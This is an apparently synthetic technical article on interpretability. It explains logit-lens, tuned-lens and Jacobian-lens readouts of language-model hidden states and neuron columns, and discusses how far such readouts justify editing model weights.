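# Vocabulary-projection readouts as grounds for editing model weights

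## Hidden states, word readouts and weight edits

A large language model computes with vectors, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. A vocabulary-projection readout, or word readout, translates such a vector into words. It multiplies the vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, which gives every entry in the model's vocabulary a score. The entries with the highest scores are the reading. The method takes little compute and needs no extra training, and researchers use it to see how a prediction develops inside a model or to guess what a single component does.

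Some researchers also use these readouts to decide which of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) to change. For example, if a model wrongly answers "Paris" and the readout of one of its components is "Paris", they might delete that component to correct the answer. Whether this is a good repair depends on how the model turns vectors into words and how editing the weights changes the vectors.

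### From tokens to logits

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token gets a starting vector, which a stack of layers then modifies. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately.

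Each part computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer, written h. Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can work out what one component contributed and subtract it. This also works for a single attention head, since the output of an attention block is itself a sum with one term per head.

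Before a model predicts the next token, a final normalization divides the last hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The Pythia models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate, while the Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per token, and the dot product of a row with the normalized state is that token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

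The MLP's output splits into smaller pieces still. The MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function f to get a list of activations a, and multiplies those by a second matrix W_out:

a = f(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out a = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here w₁ is the first column of W_out, w₂ the second, and so on. Each column belongs to one neuron and is its write direction, the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The neuron's row in W_in determines when it is active. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, point out that a neuron's contribution to a token's logit is therefore the product of its activation, which varies with the input, and the dot product of its column with the token's unembedding vector, which is fixed. A column's word list is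 based only on these dot products, so it doesn't show when the neuron is active or how strongly.

Most current models use a gated MLP, in which a third matrix produces a second list of numbers that multiplies the first. The output is still a weighted sum of columns, but the activations can easily be negative. A neuron with a negative activation lowers the scores of the words at the top of its word list.

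### The logit lens

The simplest readout of a hidden state applies the model's last two steps too early:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and tested it on GPT-2. The top tokens often looked like nonsense in the earliest layers, then like loose guesses of the right kind of word, then like the final answer. The post also explains that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation later without changing its output, in which case the lens would produce nonsense. Residual layers make that unlikely, because each one only adds to what is already there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's true output is the normalized and unembedded sum of h and all the later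 layers' additions, and setting those additions to zero gives the logit lens.

A small invented model shows what this leaves out. Its states have three coordinates and its vocabulary has four tokens. At a middle layer, the state is h = (5, 1, 1). RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is 3, and multiplies by the learned weights (0.6, 6, 3), so norm(h) = (1, 2, 1). One later layer adds (0, −2, 0), so the final state is (5, −1, 1), which normalizes to (1, −2, 1).

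| Token | Row of W_U | Logit at the middle layer | Lens probability | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 64% | −1 | 3% |
| Rome | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 24% | 2 | 64% |
| bread | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 9% | 1 | 24% |
| the | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | 3% | 0 | 9% |

The middle state decodes to Paris, but the model answers Rome. The lens correctly computes what the model would output if the last layer did nothing.

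Omitting the normalization can also change which word scores highest. Multiplying the raw state (5, 1, 1) directly by W_U gives Rome 10 and Paris 6, which reverses their ranking. Papers often leave the norm out of the printed formula to keep it short, and readers who copy that version can get the wrong words. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the stored normalization weights of a Gemma-2 model run from about −1.1 to 81.5. Gemma adds one to each weight before multiplying, so the normalization scales some coordinates many times more than others. The paper calls the unembedding without this step the incorrect lens.

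The readout is a list of tokens, and several tokens can represent the same word. To measure how far a model leans towards "yes", *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the versions with and without a capital letter and a leading space and, for the Chinese-made Qwen, of the Chinese equivalents. Vectors from inside an attention head must first be mapped into the residual stream by the head's own output matrix. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found on GPT-2 that a head's internal vector shares meaningful top words with the model's output only after this mapping. Even with these steps done properly, how well the lens works varies a good deal between models and layers.

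### Editing the weights

The common edits are all small changes to a matrix that writes into the residual stream. In the table, W is W_out, a is the list of activations, and d is a unit vector.

| Edit | New weights | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero a neuron's column | wⱼ becomes 0 | −aⱼwⱼ |
| Rescale the column by c | wⱼ becomes c wⱼ | (c − 1) aⱼwⱼ |
| Zero a head | the head's slice of the attention output matrix becomes 0 | minus whatever the head would have added |
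| Rank-one edit | W becomes W + uvᵀ | u, times the dot product of v and a |
| Remove a direction | W becomes W − ddᵀW | −d, times the dot product of d and Wa |

A rank-one edit always adds the same direction, u, in an amount that depends on how strongly the activations match a vector v. Zeroing or rescaling a column is a rank-one edit in which v selects one neuron, and removing a direction from one matrix is also a rank-one edit. Zeroing a head is a larger edit because a head can write anywhere in a subspace that often has 64 or 128 dimensions.

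Suppose the last layer of the invented model added its (0, −2, 0) through one neuron, with column (0, −1, 0) and activation 2. Zeroing the column raises Paris from 3% back to 64%. Halving it raises Paris only to 19%, and Rome remains the top prediction.

The best-known rank-one edit is ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat W as a memory that maps each activation pattern to an output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take the average pattern a₀ that the words "Space Needle" produce at one MLP, search for an output y₀ that makes the model answer "Paris", and set

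new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹a₀)ᵀ, with Λ = (y₀ − Wa₀) / ((C⁻¹a₀)ᵀa₀)

where C summarizes how activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. Neither a₀ nor y₀ comes from a word readout. Putting a₀ into the new matrix returns exactly y₀. Any other pattern a receives the same added direction Λ, in proportion to (C⁻¹a₀)ᵀa. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the total disturbance on ordinary text as small as a least-squares fit allows, but the proportion is zero only for patterns that happen to be orthogonal to C⁻¹a₀.

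### Changing one run, or changing the model

Researchers can also alter a hidden state while the model runs, without changing the weights. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes such temporary changes from lasting changes to the parameters. A temporary change can target a single token of a single prompt, and the next run starts from the original model, whereas an edited weight is present for every token of every prompt. If the neuron in the example is also active in recipes or legal text, zeroing its column changes those outputs too, and no readout taken on a prompt about cities would reveal it.

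Changing W_out by ΔW adds (ΔW)a to the MLP's output. This term varies with the input, so a weight edit is not equivalent to adding a fixed vector everywhere. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares weight changes with activation shifts in a gated MLP, for small perturbations. Shifting the MLP's input has effects of the same form as changing the matrices applied to that input, but it produces no counterpart to the (ΔW)a term. Imitating an edit to the output matrix requires a shift after the MLP that varies with the input.

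Removing a direction does carry over exactly to a weight edit, but only for the output of the edited matrix. At run time, the operation replaces a vector h with h − d(dᵀh). If h is the output Wz of some matrix W, the result equals (W − ddᵀW)z, so replacing W with W − ddᵀW makes the removal permanent, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) derives. Anything that other layers have written along d stays in the residual stream unless those layers are edited as well.

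Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a hidden state matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as saving activations from a run on one input, writing them over the corresponding activations in a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" has "France" as its top word and "Paris" third. Patching this state into a prompt that asks which city the Colosseum is in changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows that the state matters even though its top word is not the new answer.

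### Reading, use and editing

Someone who chooses a weight edit based on a readout relies on three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before: the vector reads as X, the model uses X, and changing these weights will change behaviour B and little else.

"This vector reads as X" means that X ranks near the top of the list when the vector is projected onto the vocabulary, which takes one matrix multiplication to check. The middle state of the invented model reads as Paris, but this does not show that any later layer responds to that part of the state. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between scripts, therefore treats logit lens output as a sign that information is decodable and not as direct causal evidence. The survey by Zhang and colleagues rates vocabulary projection as correlational, and useful for proposing hypotheses that other methods then test.

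"The model uses X" means that the output would be different if X were missing from the state. Only an intervention can show that, and it needs a control, because a large enough disturbance anywhere will change the output. The absence of X from the readout does little to show that the model doesn't use it. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, examined every MLP neuron in models they trained themselves and found that most act through later layers, while few show up in the logits. A neuron that acts through later layers can matter a great deal even if its word list is meaningless.

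The claim about editing concerns the weights and their effect on every input. Many components together produce a hidden state on one prompt, so even a clean patching result doesn't show which weights produced that state or what else those weights do. Testing an edit therefore requires several kinds of prompt. In one of their benchmarks, Meng and colleagues tested each edit on the new fact, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated fact that should have stayed the same.

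An edit that works on direct questions can still fail on indirect ones, as Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024). They gave GPT-J questions with a hidden middle step, such as the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The logit lens showed the unstated subject (here Spain) peaking at layers 15 to 17 and the answer at layers 21 to 24. To test whether the model used the unstated subject, they changed the hidden state just enough to lower that subject's logits. Around layers 17 to 19 this lowered the probability of the right answer, while doing the same to an unrelated token had no significant effect. So the logit lens had correctly identified the unstated subject, and the model used it to answer. But when they changed Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford with a standard edit to the shallow MLP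 layers, which serve direct questions, only the answer to the direct question changed. Asked for the capital of Picasso's country, the edited model still answered "Madrid". They traced the failure to deeper MLP layers, which hold the same fact for indirect questions, and editing those layers as well gave much better results.

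## How three lenses decode a hidden state, and where they fail

The logit lens shows what a model would output if its remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens replaces those layers with a map trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average linear effect. All three then apply the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix, so they differ only in the vector they pass to those two steps.

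| Lens | Vector passed on | What a researcher has to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | A matrix A and a vector b for each layer, trained on text |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | A matrix J for each layer, averaged from derivatives |

### The logit lens in different models

For *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the logit lens on GPT-2 as it processed a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the lens ranked "oreceptor" first at some layers, but the model's final prediction was "oregressive". After "model with 175", it ranked "million" first at some layers, but the final prediction was a comma. In most cases, the final prediction was already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

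One exception was a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but at that position the word ranks low until the last few layers. The post found that the word kept a strikingly high rank at the position of the first "plasma", so someone reading only the last token would have missed this information.

In GPT-2, the lens almost never returned the token the model had just read, even in the first layers, but Belrose and colleagues found that this token ranked first in more than half the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and of the smallest of Meta's OPT models. On GPT-Neo, an open model family built in the style of GPT-3, the lens extracts little of use. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried running the state through the model's last layer before unembedding it, but the 2.7-billion-parameter version still gave no interpretable predictions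 before layer 21.

Where the words look sensible, the probabilities can still be off. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the averages at the final layer. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which compares two distributions p and q over the vocabulary and is zero only if they are identical:

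D(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p log(p/q)

The logit lens's bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the same measure between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ about 75-fold in size, is 0.0068 bits. So if a word's probability rises from layer to layer under the logit lens, some of the rise may only reflect the bias shrinking.

The logit lens makes two assumptions that can fail. It assumes that the later layers add nothing, but their additions may have a large average. The unembedding matrix was then trained only on states that include that average, so a state without it can decode to nonsense. The lens also assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every depth. Belrose and colleagues call the failure of this assumption representational drift. They compared covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which ones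 vary together, between the layers of Pythia 12B. The matrices were less alike the farther apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. Layer 4 introduced two coordinates with such high variance that they dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them.

Because of the normalization, anything that makes the state larger shrinks every other contribution to the logits. In the invented model of the previous section, the middle state (5, 1, 1) gives Paris a logit of 3. Raising the first coordinate to 10 lowers that logit to about 2.1, which ties Paris with Rome, even though Paris's row in the unembedding matrix gives the first coordinate a positive weight. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separate the direct effect of a change in the state from this indirect effect through its size. The indirect effect was small when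 they removed sentences from prompts, but it grows with the change in the state's size, so it matters more for edits that add or remove a large vector.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to fix both faults. It passes the state through an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, before the model's last two steps:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

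Each layer has its own matrix A, which translates the directions used at that layer into those used at the last layer, and its own constant b, which represents the average of the later additions. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the average of D(p‖q) over a body of text, where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. This objective does not use the correct next word, so it does not reward the map for learning facts that the model lacks. A starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps takes under an hour on eight data-centre GPUs.

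The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the models tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and was much less biased. Its maps also carry over to nearby layers and related models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. A modest change to the weights therefore doesn't always require a new lens.

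Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens depends on the same parts of the hidden state as the model does. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and measured how much its output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model.

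A second test, on Pythia 160M, compared how the same change to a hidden state affects the lens and the model. At each layer, it replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text, then measured how closely the resulting change in the lens's distribution matched the change in the model's. The match was closer in later layers, and somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

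These tests support the tuned lens as a summary of what matters in a state on average, but they give weaker support for any single word in a readout. A direction can influence thousands of tokens at once, and the tests measured its influence over a large sample of text. The correlation can therefore be high even if, on one prompt, the lens outputs "Paris" and no later layer uses that information.

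### When the map supplies the answer

A map trained to predict the final output can show an answer at a layer before the model has computed it. In the invented model, the one later layer adds (0, −2, 0) to the middle state. If it adds the same vector on every input, training will set A to the identity and b to (0, −2, 0). The tuned lens then gives Rome 64% at the middle layer, the same as the model's final output. But Rome comes from the map here, because the middle state without b decodes as Paris and the layer that puts Rome on top hasn't run yet.

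In the extreme case, a layer contains nothing relevant to the next token, and the map does best by ignoring the state and returning a constant. Under this training objective, the best constant is the model's average output distribution, which gives high probability to common tokens such as "the" and the comma. The layer would then appear to predict common words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the matrix A was practically the identity, and deleting b almost eliminated the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens. So nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at those depths came from b, which is the same for every input.

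That finding bears on the claim that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates, which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) make in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early choices. The logit lens, in contrast, ranks rare tokens highest at the same early layers.

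They ran several checks on whether the common words came from the lens:

- They compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average at the final layer. The two matched, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers.
- They pointed out that every layer's map has the same training objective, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers.
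- They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the objective cut by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction.

The matching averages don't settle the matter, because a map that returned the model's average output for every input would pass this check perfectly. The fact that common tokens dominate only in early layers doesn't settle it either, since a map is most likely to fall back on a constant where the state contains the least information. Cutting the weight of "the" is a better test, because it makes the objective unlikely to favour "the" merely for its frequency. But training may still have made b raise common tokens in general, including "the". Deleting b, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Sonnet 4.5, would test this directly. Until someone does so on these four models, the safer conclusion is that their early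 layers contain little that a linear map can use to predict the next word.

Gupta and colleagues have firmer evidence for another claim, that models first gather the permitted answers and then choose among them. They copied the hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. This test doesn't use a lens, and in three of the models the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers on top. In Llama3-8B the lens placed the switch too late, partly because it ranked "neutral", which wasn't an option, among the top answers.

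### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It measures what the later layers do to a state instead of training a map to imitate their result. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes when coordinate j of the hidden state changes slightly. Through the attention heads, a change at one token can also affect the final states of later tokens. The lens therefore averages over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward:

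J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Each layer has its own J. Gurnee and colleagues computed theirs from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but ten texts were enough to do better than the other two lenses.

Setting J to the identity matrix gives softmax(W_U norm(h)), which is the logit lens. At a token's own position, the final state is h plus everything the later layers add. Its derivative with respect to h is therefore the identity plus the derivative of those additions, which the logit lens leaves out.

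This also explains why the Jacobian lens works despite drift. A rotation that later layers undo would make the logit lens fail, but the Jacobian lens would still return the same words, because the derivative of the later layers includes the step that undoes the rotation.

The readouts often show something other than the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens returned "orange" over a range of layers. It returned "edly", the token the model was about to write, only in the last layers.

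They then compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out an unstated word, such as the middle step of a two-step question. Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens ranked the unstated word highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and large on the other four, which included poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall. It found almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the token after the position they read was a full stop or a line break. They also report that ablating or swapping the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output more than ablating or swapping the other lenses' directions.

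The order is reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. So the tuned lens is better for predicting what a model will output, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps. The tuned lens could easily mislead an editor who wants to change an intermediate step, because it tends to show the final answer instead.

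### What the average leaves out

The derivative on a single prompt describes what the later layers do on that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over many prompts because they want the words that a state tends to produce across contexts, not its role in one of them. As a result, the lens can be wrong about a particular context.

Suppose the last layer of the invented model adds twice the state's second coordinate to that coordinate after some prompts, and subtracts the same amount after others. The middle state (5, 1, 1) then becomes either (5, 3, 1), and the model answers Paris, or (5, −1, 1), and it answers Rome. The derivative for that coordinate is 3 in the first case and −1 in the second. If both cases are equally common, the average is 1 and J is the identity, so the Jacobian lens gives Paris 64% on every prompt, including those where the model answers Rome.

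The Jacobian lens also has no constant term, so it omits anything a layer adds regardless of the input. If the last layer always adds (0, −2, 0), the derivative of that addition with respect to the state is zero, J is again the identity, and the lens decodes the state as Paris. The tuned lens predicts the output correctly in this case, but the Jacobian lens doesn't.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the average derivative is a good linear summary of the later layers. Let f be the function from the hidden state to the average of the current and future final states. The best straight-line fit to f, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

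W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. To relate it to the Jacobian lens, they use integration by parts, which turns the average derivative of f into an expression without derivatives:

average Jacobian = −average of f(h) s(h)ᵀ

Here s(h) is the gradient of the log probability density of the hidden states. If those states are Gaussian with mean μ, then s(h) = −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives exactly W*. For any other distribution, s(h) has an extra term, and the average Jacobian can differ from the best fit.

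The average derivative and the best-fitting slope can differ by a factor of three even with one coordinate. Let f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h follows a standard Gaussian distribution, both quantities are 3. If h is almost always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the line that best fits the two clusters has a slope of about 1. This is because the derivative measures how steep the curve is within each cluster, while the fitted line mainly follows the change between them.

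A second error remains even with the best slope, because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink towards the output. They attribute the Jacobian lens's failure in early layers to the larger errors there, where many nonlinear layers still follow.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses a variant that keeps some of the differences between contexts. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights.

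Pairs of positions also contribute unevenly to the average. Yan and colleagues computed the squared size of the derivative, which they call its energy, for every pair of source and target positions, and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the energy. Many of these linked a token to its own output, and others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the top 20% of pairs, the unstated word appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. With the top 1%, the average fell to 16.5. Two-step questions didn't benefit. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress, and their count doesn't show how often the same words appear on prompts where they are irrelevant.

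The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that all three lenses can name only single tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words from the average hidden states that precede them, but say it has some of the tuned lens's faults. The vocabulary also differs between models. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found that the tokenizer of Qwen3.6-27B has no single token for a space followed by a digit, which ruled out any test whose answer was a number. In one model, searching for "Spanish" without its leading space reduced the hits from 10 out of 36 to none.

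Much of a state doesn't translate into words. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states as sums of at most about 25 of the lens's word directions, and these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. A list of sensible words may therefore describe only a small part of the state.

### Rescaling the residual stream

Some numbers computed from a lens depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Mazaheri's argument starts from the fact that in most current models each layer normalizes its input, so doubling the residual stream doesn't change what the layer computes. Imagine a second network that computes the same outputs as the first but multiplies the state after layer ℓ by some positive number a_ℓ. Each layer's additions grow by the same factor, so the sum stays in proportion, and the final normalization removes the last factor. No input can tell the two networks apart. But their Jacobians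 differ:

new J_ℓ = (a_final / a_ℓ) J_ℓ

The rescaling does not change the word readout. The new state is a_ℓh, so the new J times the new state is a_final Jh, and the normalization removes a_final. The logit lens readout does not change either.

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onward. The model's logits changed by at most 0.000014, which is rounding error. The average diagonal entry of J exactly doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20.

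Anything that changes under this rescaling reflects how a network stores its states, not the function it computes. This includes the size of J and the length of a hidden state relative to those at other depths. Yan and colleagues report that the energy of the derivatives falls with depth. In Mazaheri's doubled network, the energy before layer 20 would be four times as large with no change in any output, so this trend can't be evidence about what the model computes. Yan and colleagues also find that a few pairs of positions dominate within a layer. Rescaling doesn't affect this finding, because it multiplies every pair in that layer by the same factor. Weights have the same problem across layers. Someone who picks neurons to edit by comparing the lengths of their write directions across layers is comparing numbers with no common unit.

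The tuned lens lacks this protection. Doubling the state doubles Ah but not b, so the words can change. A tuned lens fitted to one version of the network has to be refitted for the other.

Mazaheri notes that the argument is limited because changing the scale from layer to layer requires an extra multiplication that standard models don't have on the path that carries the state forward. The rescaled network computes the same function, but with a slightly different architecture.

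Rescaling leaves a word's rank unchanged, but the way a researcher scores that rank can still change the result. Mazaheri measured how much higher the name of a passage's language ranked in readouts from Qwen3.6-27B when the question depended on that language. The effect peaked at layer 26 when scored by the percentage of the vocabulary ranked below the name, but at layer 41 when scored by the logarithm of the rank. With about 248,000 tokens in the vocabulary, first and 25th place differ by only about 0.01 percentage points, so the percentile score barely reflects changes near the top of the list. If an editor used these readouts to choose a layer, switching scales would move the choice by 15 layers.

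### Patchscopes and agreement between decoders

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself as the decoder. The researcher copies a hidden state into a second prompt, such as an instruction to repeat or describe whatever is at a certain position, and lets the model continue from there. This decoder is nonlinear and can produce several words. It also runs many more layers of computation on the state, so the model may compute an answer that the original state didn't yet contain. The tuned lens has the same problem, but its map is far less powerful.

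*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on 8,864 steps of written reasoning from three models, checking whether each method decoded the correct final answer from the hidden state at each step. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In every middle-layer disagreement, Patchscopes decoded the answer and the logit lens didn't. At the final layer, the logit lens alone decoded it on 1.5% of steps.

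Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative and rarely reports an answer that isn't there. But agreement at middle layers would also be 75.6%, with no disagreements in the other direction, if the logit lens had never found the answer and Patchscopes had found it on 24.4% of steps. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's output, so the extra answers that Patchscopes found there were not what the model was about to write. They may have been present in the state for later use, or the second prompt may have led the model to produce them.

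Li and colleagues also trained tuned lenses, which gave the same result as the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps. This is surprising given the large differences that Gurnee and colleagues and Belrose and colleagues found in early layers. But agreement was much easier to reach here, because the test checked only whether one token passed a threshold, not whether the whole distribution matched. Li and colleagues also fitted their maps on only 30 examples, which may have left them close to the logit lens.

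How well decoders agree depends heavily on depth. In Sonnet 4.5, with depth running from 0 to 100, Gurnee and colleagues found four ranges:

| Depth | Agreement between the three lenses |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | Almost never the same top word; none of the readouts is meaningful |
| about 38–58 | The Jacobian lens begins to find intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly misses |
| about 62–92 | The logit lens moves towards the Jacobian lens; the tuned lens differs from both |
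| The last few layers | All three give the next token |

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found smaller differences in Minerva-7B. It counted the prompts on which each lens detected a suppressed token, one that the model represents but doesn't output. In the first 35% of the network, the Jacobian lens detected one on 14 prompts and the logit lens on 12. Between 61% and 94% of the depth, the counts were 25 and 21. In the early layers each lens caught cases that the other missed, so the Jacobian lens's higher total doesn't mean it is right whenever the two disagree.

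Agreement between the lenses is nearly automatic in the last layers, because little computation is left for them to treat differently. Agreement in earlier layers is better evidence that a state contains some piece of information, but, like a single readout, it isn't evidence that the model uses that information. In one of Mazaheri's tests, the prompt contained a passage in one of 20 languages and asked only whether the passage included a question mark. A single linear map, trained across several kinds of question, still identified the language from the hidden state 57.5% of the time, compared with 9% when Mazaheri shuffled the labels.

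## Reading words from the weight matrices themselves

A hidden state exists only while the model runs, but the vectors that neurons add to it are part of the weights. A researcher can therefore read a neuron without giving the model any input. The reading takes the neuron's write direction w, applies the learned weights g of the final normalization, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

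r = W_U (g ⊙ w)

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If the model uses LayerNorm, the researcher first subtracts the mean of w's coordinates from each coordinate. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) builds the same steps into the rows of W_U, which gives identical scores. Sorting r produces the word readout. A positive activation raises the tokens at the top of the list and lowers those at the bottom.

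On a given input, the neuron's direct effect on the logits is r multiplied by a/s, where a is its activation and s is the size by which the final normalization divides the state. The neuron in the invented model has the column (0, −1, 0), and g is (0.6, 6, 3), so r is −6 for Paris and 0 for the other three words. With a = 2 and s = 3, the neuron lowers Paris's logit by 4, from 3 to −1, which made the model answer Rome.

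As with hidden states, leaving out g can change which word ranks first. For the column (3, 1, 0), Rome scores 6 and Paris 4 without g, but Rome scores 3.6 and Paris 7.8 with it.

The formula leaves out any later layer that responds to the neuron, so an accurate column reading can still give the wrong idea of what the neuron does.

### How many columns show a concept

Geva and colleagues tested whether people find meaning in such lists. They drew ten columns at random from each layer of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and of the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Graduate students in natural language processing read the top 30 tokens of each column and looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. They classified each pattern as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM only, names. One GPT-2 column had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and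 "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

| Vectors | Top tokens that fit a concept, GPT-2 | Top tokens that fit a concept, WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| MLP columns | 37% | 55% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread | 16% | 23% |
| Whole MLP outputs, not counting stopwords and punctuation | 12% | 20% |

The share for columns ranged across layers from about 20% to 65% in GPT-2 and from 40% to 70% in WikiLM. With only ten columns per layer, some of that variation is probably due to chance.

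The percentages are shares of tokens, not of columns. The average column had 1.1 concepts in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, but the random vectors also averaged about 0.5, so a pattern among a few tokens is weak evidence about any one column. Semantic patterns are better evidence, because in GPT-2 they covered 24.9% of the columns' top tokens and only 4% of the random vectors'. That baseline comes from only ten random vectors. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because the annotators saw the tokens without context and could miss patterns that require special knowledge, such as European villages near rivers.

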